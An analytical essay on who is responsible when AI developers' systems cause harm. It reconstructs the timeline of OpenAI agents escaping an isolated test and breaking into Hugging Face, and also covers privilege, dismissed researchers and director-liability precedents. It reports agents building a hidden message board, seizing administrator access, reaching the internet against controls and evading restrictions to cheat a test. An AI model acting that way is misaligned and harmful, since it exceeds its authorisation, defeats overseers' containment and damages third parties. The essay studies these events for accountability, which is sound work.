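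Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the chief operating officer knew about the stray passwords on 6 March, a court can make her admit it even if she also told a lawyer, but it can't ask what she said to the lawyer. Copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make it privileged either, although staff at Google seem to have hoped it would in the case brought by Epic Games.

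Companies often have lawyers direct incident investigations, partly to keep the results privileged, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. An AI developer that routinely investigates its incidents would likewise have trouble claiming that it investigated a particular one only for its lawyers.

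Privilege also gives a company a legitimate reason to withhold some documents from outside researchers it has invited. Disclosing legal advice to an outsider usually ends the protection, so if Anthropic showed METR its lawyers' analysis, it might later have to show it to anyone who sued. Excluding privileged material from METR's reports is reasonable as long as Anthropic doesn't run its ordinary safety reviews through the legal department. If every safety committee recommendation began with a request for legal advice, the exclusion could cover most of what an investigator needs.

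In court, a company that withholds a document as privileged has to describe it well enough for the other side to challenge that claim, and a judge can read the document in private to decide. Invited researchers have no judge to resolve such disputes, but they could ask the company to list the date, author and recipients of every document it has withheld as privileged. If a memo withheld as legal advice went to twenty people and none of them was a lawyer, the researchers would have reason to question the claim.

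### The three dismissed researchers

Employees can tell outsiders which records exist, often the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about how freely staff may talk to outsiders.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team had called them in during September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. The Information, a news site, had just published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

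OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in their open letter. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and told the Journal they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to the team that worked with METR, and he had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app. Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said OpenAI had authorised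 him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what the complaint was.

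Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and many people in Silicon Valley use them. The setting alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak, just as Sutskever's disappearing email is weak evidence that he had something to hide. The deleted chats might also have been the best proof that the researchers leaked nothing. A safety researcher who talks to an outside investigator should ideally use a channel whose messages both their organisations retain.

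California's SB 53 gave them some protection if they counted as safety staff under the law. It covers reports to officials, as well as concerns raised with a manager or with a colleague who has authority to correct the problem. Balesni said he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. At least some of those conversations might qualify if he reasonably believed that the new designs were as dangerous as the law requires. If a court found that a protected report had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

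SB 53 doesn't protect messages to an outside researcher, even one invited by the company to investigate. This is a serious gap because companies now expect their staff to talk to embedded evaluators, and Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to them. Legislators could extend the protection to anything employees tell a company-appointed evaluator. Each agreement between a company and an evaluator could also include a one-page list of what staff may discuss and on which channels.

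The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may know of a leak that it can't describe without making it worse. But several of the disputed facts should be easy to check. OpenAI's records should show whether anyone there authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and the IT department should have Wang's request to remove her access. Someone both sides trusted could read those records and the policies in force at the time in an afternoon, without learning anything about Astra's design.

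### Which records a company could show in confidence

Companies have secrets worth protecting. If the design of a leading model leaked, competitors could copy it for free, and details of how an agent broke into a company could help someone do it again. According to the Journal, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR and others from seeing the company's intellectual property. Anthropic also withholds model architectures from METR because it considers them especially likely to leak.

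Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few carefully chosen ones probably add little. Anthropic already lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted risk reports, so six evaluators using company laptops increase the number of readers only slightly. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to material that only certain members of its own staff may see. Courts similarly protect trade secrets by letting the other side's lawyers and experts read documents that their client can't.

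It also helps to separate the kinds of record, because most of the secrecy is needed for only a few of them:

| Record | Reason for secrecy | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, waivers, objections and answers | Objectors' names, and occasional technical details | Investigators in full, the public in summary |
| Test results and agents' transcripts | They may help an attacker | Investigators on company premises, the public after repairs |
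| Staff messages about a decision | Personal and unrelated matters | Investigators, for agreed people and dates |
| Model architecture and training code | Competitors and thieves | One or two technical experts, only if a finding depends on it |
| Customers' data | Privacy | Investigators, with names removed where possible |
| Legal advice | Privilege | Nobody outside, unless the company waives privilege, but investigators get a list |

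Someone outside the company should settle disputes about what belongs in each row. Both sides could choose a retired judge or a security expert before the work begins, since they are unlikely to agree on anyone once they have started arguing.

The records that best show who was responsible usually contain the fewest trade secrets. The full record of the coding agent's release named the chief operating officer, gave the times of the objection and her answer, and mentioned some old passwords that the testers had planted. A competitor could not build anything with this information. If a developer cites intellectual property in refusing to show such a record even in confidence, an investigator should ask it to identify the words that reveal a trade secret.

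## Reconstructing responsibility for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is mostly about the agents, but a few scattered passages cover what people at the company noticed and how they responded. An investigator can work out from those passages when the important decisions were made, but not who made them.

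OpenAI had an interest in how the report turned out. Its admissions are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that its own staff missed, but statements that protect its leaders need more checking. The outside researchers OpenAI invited couldn't do that checking because their terms of reference didn't cover human decisions.

### The timeline

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did | Days since the previous entry | Distance from the start of the intrusion |
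|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | – | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents using such a board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 32 | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service, and took it offline | 8 | 6 days before |
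| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | 2 | 4 days before |
| 11 July | None reported. The intrusion into Hugging Face began, and lasted until 13 July | 4 | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Another alert went off, and responders began stopping the evaluations | 3 | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible | 1 | 9 days after |

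Somebody at OpenAI had evidence about six and a half weeks before the intrusion that agents were getting out, and responders had evidence of a related problem two weeks before it. The first interval could be off by several days because OpenAI dates the late-May observation only to "around the same time" as events on 26 May.

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but better alarms help when nobody knows about a problem, and some people at OpenAI had known since the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The evaluations still continued until early July and then restarted.

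Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation. This fits the period between 7 and 19 July, for which OpenAI mentions no alert. But alarms went off on 27 June and 5 July, and people responded to them. OpenAI doesn't say whether those people told the researchers.

OpenAI's report ends with a list of key technical events. The list includes 5 July, when responders opened a security incident, and 19 July, when they began stopping the evaluations. It omits the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. The omission may be innocent, since all three are in the main text and OpenAI calls the list technical. But anyone who reads only the list will miss the three occasions when a different decision might have prevented the attack.

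The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for serious alerts only afterwards.

By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models involved. On 29 July, the company shut down another version it had since found. An investigator should ask who made the first report and what they had checked.

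### Who decided at each point

OpenAI identifies people only by role, and sometimes omits even the role. The first row of the table is based on a newspaper account, and the other rows are based on OpenAI's report.

| Decision | Evidence available at the time | Role and person named | Authority to stop | Recorded objection | Missing document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely to monitor tests, months earlier | Employees' warnings, as reported | "Executives", no names | Presumably the executives | Two employees, by email | The emails, the replies and the approval of the test set-up |
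| What to do about the late-May observation | An agent on the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team, no names | Unstated | None | The team's notes, and a list of who received them |
| Whether to stop the run on 27 June | An alert, which responders linked to the message board and movement through the network | On-call response staff, no names | Unstated | None | The incident ticket, with the reasons for the advice and its recipient |
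| How to respond on 5 and 6 July | Administrator-level compromise of a shared service | Responders, and the leaders in charge of incident response, no names | Responders took the service offline | None | The briefing those leaders received |
| Whether to restart on 7 July | The compromise and the repairs | No role or name | Unstated | None | The approval to restart, with any conditions |
| When to stop the evaluations on 19 July | A new alert, and Hugging Face's public disclosure | Responders, no names | Responders stopped the evaluations | None | The paging log and the order to stop |

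On 27 June, according to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to stop, and The Next Web wrote that they "decided" it. Both verbs imply that the staff made the decision, which OpenAI's "advised" does not. If the staff advised a research manager who then chose to continue, the manager was the decision owner. If nobody else took part, the on-call staff made the decision in practice, whether or not they had the authority.

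Responders probably had the power to stop the run, because they took a whole service offline on 5 July and stopped the evaluations on 19 July. But this is only an inference, since executives may have approved those later steps.

OpenAI gives even less detail about the restart, writing only that "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." An investigator should probably start here, because this was the last human decision OpenAI describes before the intrusion.

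The restart may have been reasonable. Responders had found a security hole, removed a password that many tests shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the software's maker. A competent security team would respond to any software bug in much the same way. The agents then escaped through a different hole that nobody knew about.

On the other hand, the team had repaired the software without changing the models, and agents that had taken over a service once were likely to try again. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from the test environment. Doing that two weeks earlier would have disrupted a lot of other research, but someone should have had to weigh that disruption and record the decision.

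Whoever approved the restart may not have known about the earlier warnings. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. But an internal team had seen a message board in late May, and responders had identified one on 27 June.

So either nobody told the leaders, or somebody told them and they didn't understand what it meant. "Not apparent" could describe either case. That account also suits the leaders best, so an investigator should check it against their messages.

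Claims about what "OpenAI" knew are risky for the same reason. The Next Web reported that the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. But OpenAI's account shows only that one team had seen forbidden internet access. It doesn't show that the team knew about the flaw, and some agents were getting online by another route at the time.

### The employees' emailed warnings

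About a month after OpenAI published its report, The New York Times ran a less flattering account, which DT Next reprinted. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

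The Times states that the employees "were ignored", though by its own account the executives replied with a reason and overrode the warning. If that account is right, this is worse for the executives in one respect, because they can't claim that they never saw the warning.

Times reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so the warnings almost certainly existed. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less well supported, because it depends on employees who spoke anonymously. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that doesn't make its reporting wrong.

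OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the reply as the Times reports it, he neither confirmed nor denied the email exchange.

OpenAI's report partly supports the substance of the warning. The company concedes that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding and not on research work such as these evaluations. The report doesn't mention any employee complaints about this. OpenAI also describes its network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. If the Times describes the emails accurately, some executives had by then been warned that monitoring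 was too weak.

The Times also reported that, according to employees, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved.

Together, the two claims don't show that Brockman and Stuckey rejected the warnings. The account doesn't identify the executives who answered the emails, and it doesn't connect either man to the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July. Someone who makes many security decisions may have had no part in these. The manager of a research programme, for example, might have made the final decisions about its tests.

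The Times quotes Stuckey in only one exchange, which concerned a separate matter. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. That exchange is poor evidence of how he would have treated a colleague's warning months earlier.

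### Hindsight bias

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, which is called hindsight bias. The alert of 27 June now looks like an obvious warning because everyone knows what happened on 11 July. The on-call staff presumably saw it among many alerts that led nowhere. Because it came from a hacking test, they may also have taken signs of hacking to mean that the test was working.

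Some invented numbers show how the bias works and why it isn't a complete excuse. Suppose 2 in every 100 alerts like this one come before a serious incident. Staff who always let the run continue will be right 98 times out of 100, but an investigator who arrives after an incident will see only one of the two failures, so their judgement will look terrible to her.

But suppose that stopping a run costs one day of work, while an incident costs the equivalent of 1,000 days. On average, each decision to continue then costs:

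0.02 × 1,000 = 20 days

Stopping every time would be the better policy, even though 98 of the 100 stops would be unnecessary. So the staff could be right that an incident was unlikely and still have given bad advice. The company should have worked out the policy in advance and put it in the staff's instructions, since nobody can work it out well in the middle of a shift.

An investigator can reduce the bias by showing the original ticket to experienced responders from other companies. She would remove the names and dates, mix the ticket with nine others that didn't lead to incidents, and ask which runs they would stop. If four out of five would have stopped this run, the advice was probably poor. If none would, she should look at how the industry trains its responders before she blames anyone at OpenAI. Some responders may recognise the ticket because the incident is famous, which would make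 the test less reliable.

Some judgements don't depend on hindsight. OpenAI writes that its network controls existed partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound activity. The team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May was therefore seeing the failure the controls should have prevented. It didn't have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to realise that somebody should deal with the access. Thompson's test of probable mistakes applies to the restart too, since by 7 July agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service.

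OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open whether they should have. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, which would make its scale hard to predict. Another escape was probably foreseeable, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company seems much less so.

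It is also unfair to judge OpenAI's staff by a rule that the company adopted later. The 30-minute rule it announced in August would have required them to pause the run after the alert of 27 June, because they knew the alert wasn't false. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making them.

### What the evidence supports so far

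OpenAI, as a company, helped cause the incident by choosing to run the evaluations in that environment without the safeguards it uses in its products. It also had the duty to contain its own agents. Inside the company, an individual may have misjudged the danger, people may have failed to pass on what they knew, or leaders may have knowingly accepted the risk. More than one of these could be true.

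The advice of 27 June is the obvious candidate for an individual misjudgement. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July. If a routine check on 27 June would have revealed the access, somebody probably made a mistake by not doing one. If the signs were hard to find, or if nobody had told the on-call staff to look, the staff deserve little blame.

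Better advice also might not have prevented the intrusion. Many other tests used the same service, so stopping one run might have achieved little. An intervention in late May might have achieved more. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had the message board and internet access, and that its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions.

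The evidence best supports a failure to escalate. Two groups saw the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it in early July. OpenAI has since promised rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must respond. It also says it will "clarify decision rights" over pausing an activity and approving its return. That plan suggests that in June it was unclear who could stop or restart a run, although a company might clarify rules that were already fairly clear.

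If that is what happened, then on Thompson's view much of the responsibility passes to the people who designed the process or could have repaired it. OpenAI hasn't identified them. It is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and the findings of that review would be an obvious record to request.

A leadership choice is a plausible explanation, but this explanation depends heavily on the Times account. If executives with authority over testing turned down better monitoring to meet a release date, they knowingly took a risk. Whether that choice contributed to the attack depends on what the employees had asked for. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have raised the alarm in time to act, so the refusal mattered a great deal if the employees wanted something similar, but may have made no difference if they wanted something else.

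Unclear authority may also have outlasted the August reforms. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. That is four times the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows. No court has tested the claim, and in August OpenAI was still building tools to end evaluations automatically when staff don't respond.

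On this evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can fairly blame a particular person for the attack.

### What officials have alleged

By late November 2026, state officials had sent letters and subpoenas and filed a lawsuit over the incident, but none of these is a finding. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI's report gives little detail about who checked the environment before the evaluations began, or how.

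California sued two OpenAI organisations on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists "Does 1-100" as defendants, a placeholder for people or companies the state can't yet identify. The state blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety. This may be right, but it doesn't identify who approved the restart on 7 July.

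The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Only ignoring them requires that someone knew about them. Six days later, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. That is a stronger accusation, and it requires proof that someone with authority saw the red flags.

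The state may not have that proof yet. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted external communications. External communications wouldn't include the incident ticket of 27 June or the approval to restart. OpenAI disputes the general charge. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

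The state says the figure of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents came from OpenAI itself. The dates of those incidents matter more than the total for judging the decisions made in June and July. Several similar escapes in the spring would have made another in July much easier to foresee, while incidents from September would show only that the problem continued.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI learned of the loss of control. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, OpenAI partly credits its own alert of 19 July, which led it to find Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contact the company. Hugging Face should have its own copies of the messages the two companies exchanged from 17 to 20 July, so an investigator wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's.

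### Records that would settle the question

The same record could point to any of the three explanations, depending on what is in it:

| Record | Individual misjudgement | Failure to escalate | Leadership choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late-May team's notes and messages | Somebody recognised a serious breach, had a duty to report it, and didn't | The report went to someone who had no duty to act on it | A leader read the report and let the tests continue |
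| The 27 June ticket, with its edit history | Staff skipped a check that their instructions required | Staff asked for a decision and nobody with authority replied | A manager told them to keep the run going |
| The on-call instructions in force that day | They required staff to stop the run or call a manager | They didn't cover agents that break out of a test | They put finishing tests ahead of investigating alerts |
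| The briefing to leaders on 5 and 6 July | Its author knew about the message board and left it out | Its author had never heard what responders found in June | It described the message board and the earlier escapes |
| The approval to restart on 7 July | One person restarted the evaluations without permission | The approver saw a list of repairs and nothing about earlier escapes | The approver knew about the escapes and accepted the risk |
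| The employees' emails and the replies | A manager promised to pass the warning on and forgot | The warning never reached anyone with authority over testing | Executives with that authority refused better monitoring to save time |

The investigator should read these records together, because a ticket that ends with "told to continue" is evidence of a leadership choice only if a leader gave the instruction and knew what the responders had found.

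She should also find out soon whether the records still exist. OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage on 5 July, so much of the technical evidence from before then should have survived, but staff messages may not have. When the attorneys general wrote on 4 August, messages from 26 May were 70 days old and those from 27 June were 38 days old. If OpenAI's chat software deletes messages after a month and nobody had turned that off by late July, both sets could be gone.

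Legal privilege could also limit access to the records. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response, and CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the experts who assisted them. OpenAI may therefore claim privilege over some of the later analysis. It would find that much harder for a ticket that an on-call engineer wrote on 27 June as part of the job.

Of these records, the approval to restart the hacking evaluations would probably be the most useful to an investigator. It would show who accepted the risk four days before the attack and what that person knew. If no such approval exists, someone restarted the evaluations without a written reason two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. That would at first be evidence of a failure in the company's process. It would be evidence against a particular person only if the rules in force on 7 July made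 that person responsible for approving the restart.

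## Consequences for companies and named people

If a record showed who approved restarting OpenAI's hacking evaluations, somebody would still have to decide the consequences for that person, the executives above them, and the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the possible consequences as correction, remediation, institutional change and, where warranted, sanction. A developer can impose all of these on itself, while courts, regulators and parliaments can impose some of them, usually years later.

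### What a developer can impose on itself

Suppose the board of the company that sold the coding agent has read the complete record of the 9 March release. It knows that the chief operating officer overrode an engineer's objection in writing, set an expiry date for the waiver, and left the agent on sale for two weeks after that date.

The board could tell engineers to repair the fault, for example by having the release software withdraw any agent whose waiver has expired. This costs little, and the company would probably do it anyway to keep its customers. The board could hold back the next version until an outsider has tested it, which would cost revenue. It could cut the chief operating officer's bonus or move her to another job. It could also dismiss the chief executive or require its own approval for such releases.

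The company would be judging itself, which is a problem because its directors may have approved the strategy that made everyone hurry, and they may like the people they have to judge. Even dismissal can be a mild penalty. Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, and he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. His removal still counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition, but it's unlikely to deter his successor.

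### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also promise a consequence in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

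A serious argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone could fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. In that case, a careful company's promise to pause would have little value.

But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. The new condition also means the company doesn't have to pause when its rivals are close, which is when it has the strongest commercial reasons to cut corners.

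Anthropic did not have to break a rule to remove its pause commitment. Under the version of the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board was also best placed to make the executives keep the commitment. An investigator could hold Anthropic to it for a decision made in January 2026, but not for the same decision in March.

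The new policy added regular Risk Reports, so Anthropic now explains itself more often, but it has promised less about what will follow. The company can still choose to pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it voluntarily halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

It would be a modest improvement if any weakening of a safety commitment took effect only six months after the company published it. A company then couldn't drop a rule in the week the rule became inconvenient, though the delay wouldn't stop a company that plans ahead.

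Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that lets an outsider order developers to stop. It would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, just as many treaties require a set number of countries to join first. This addresses the objection to pausing alone, at least among those who sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law will eventually be necessary because a developer facing a very expensive stop could still withdraw from the contract.

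### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September 2026. According to Reuters' account of that story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI has shown that test results can stop a release, at some disadvantage to itself.

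It's harder to say how much this would restrain the company next time. The decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and days after OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models because of another escape. Officials in several states were already asking questions. A company under that much scrutiny might stop a release that it would otherwise have allowed.

Withholding a product prevents a future harm, but it doesn't establish who restarted the evaluations on 7 July or whether that person should be disciplined. The coverage did not identify who had shelved the model or what requirements it would have to meet before OpenAI released it.

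OpenAI could fix the last problem by publishing its conditions for release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state in advance which tests and incident reviews it must complete before taking the next step. If OpenAI then released the model without meeting its own conditions, it would have to explain why, which would be much harder than explaining a failure to meet unpublished ones.

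### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Shareholders can ask a court to decide some of these questions. Delaware law governs both OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to stay informed about serious risks. A shareholder who sues must show either that the directors set up no system for reporting such risks to them, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

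For two decades, such oversight claims nearly always failed. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, board minutes that recorded no regular discussion of food safety helped a shareholder's claim. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports that a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the claim.

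Blue Bell's facilities had allegedly tested positive for listeria since 2013. Yet the board had no written procedures for food safety, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. The court held that the company's nominal compliance with federal food regulations did not imply that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer could be in the same position if it published its safety framework and filed every report on time, but its directors never discussed either.

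The Boeing case followed in 2021. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Shareholders used their inspection rights to obtain board records, then sued. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board set aside no regular time for it, and that management's reports dealt mostly with production and costs. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem.

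In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against Boeing's directors. Boeing had already handed over records, but they did not show that the directors regularly discussed safety. If the directors had done so, their minutes would presumably show it, and Boeing would have had every reason to produce those minutes. The judge could therefore infer that the discussions had not taken place.

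The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded that boards should document their oversight in records they can produce when shareholders demand them. That is good advice, but some companies will follow it by adding "safety was discussed" to all their minutes. A shareholder who reads that line should ask for the papers the directors had at the meeting.

Neither ruling is a finding of guilt, because at this stage of a case the judge assumes that the shareholders' factual claims are true and asks only whether they would add up to a breach. Both cases got past that stage because of gaps in the minutes. To win at trial, the shareholders would have had to prove not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job.

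The SolarWinds case shows that directors can oversee a risk poorly without being held liable. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into its customers, including American government agencies. Shareholders sued, and alleged that the full board had received no reports on cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. The board had delegated cybersecurity to committees, and although the committees had done the job poorly, the judge saw no sign of bad faith. He also noted that the directors had not let the company break any law.

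Boeing's directors agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The company also promised to appoint a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsman for employees with safety concerns. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. None of it went to the families of the dead, who had to bring their own claims.

People harmed by an AI system would be in the same position as those families. In the invented case, the patient whose records the agent copied has no shares in the developer, so she would probably have to sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American ruling about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo at risk. An AI developer therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing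 that its competitors were equally lax.

Kierans and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, since a judge may consult a standard without following it. But a patient's lawyer could still ask why a developer had ignored one.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In British banking, named managers can be fined personally. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to divide certain responsibilities, which the Bank of England says are specified in its rulebook, among individual senior managers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business it covers follows the rules. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that plan before the regime began, so the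 regulator has to prove that they did not.

In April 2018 TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform built by SABIS, the computing arm of TSB's Spanish owner. The data arrived intact, but many customers couldn't use online banking or make payments, and all 550 branches had trouble. TSB did not return to normal until December.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the migration, sets out his duties and where he fell short. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

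On 5 April, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready, while acknowledging that some tests were unfinished. SABIS relied on confirmations from its own suppliers, but some of these had not yet arrived, and the suppliers' statements came with caveats. The regulator found that these were to some extent statements of good intention rather than fact.

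Abarca then contributed a paragraph to the memo that recommended going ahead. He said in it that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the letter was reliable, but he did not explain why. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had gone live earlier.

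Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) explains how two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), divided the bank's fine. The full sums were:

| Who paid | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| TSB | FCA fine | £29.75 million |
| TSB | PRA fine | £18.9 million |
| TSB | Compensation to customers | £32.7 million |
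| Carlos Abarca | PRA fine of £116,600, less 30 per cent for settling early | £81,620 |

Abarca's fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the bank's. But British rules generally stop a firm from paying such a fine for an employee, so it probably affected him more than the settlement affected Boeing's directors.

The notice attributes the technical faults mostly to configuration, capacity and coding, and states only that his failings contributed to the disruption. It acknowledges that he was instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, and that he and the bank believed throughout that it would not go ahead until they were ready. It does not accuse him of dishonesty. He lost because he had vouched for a supplier based on a letter he should have questioned.

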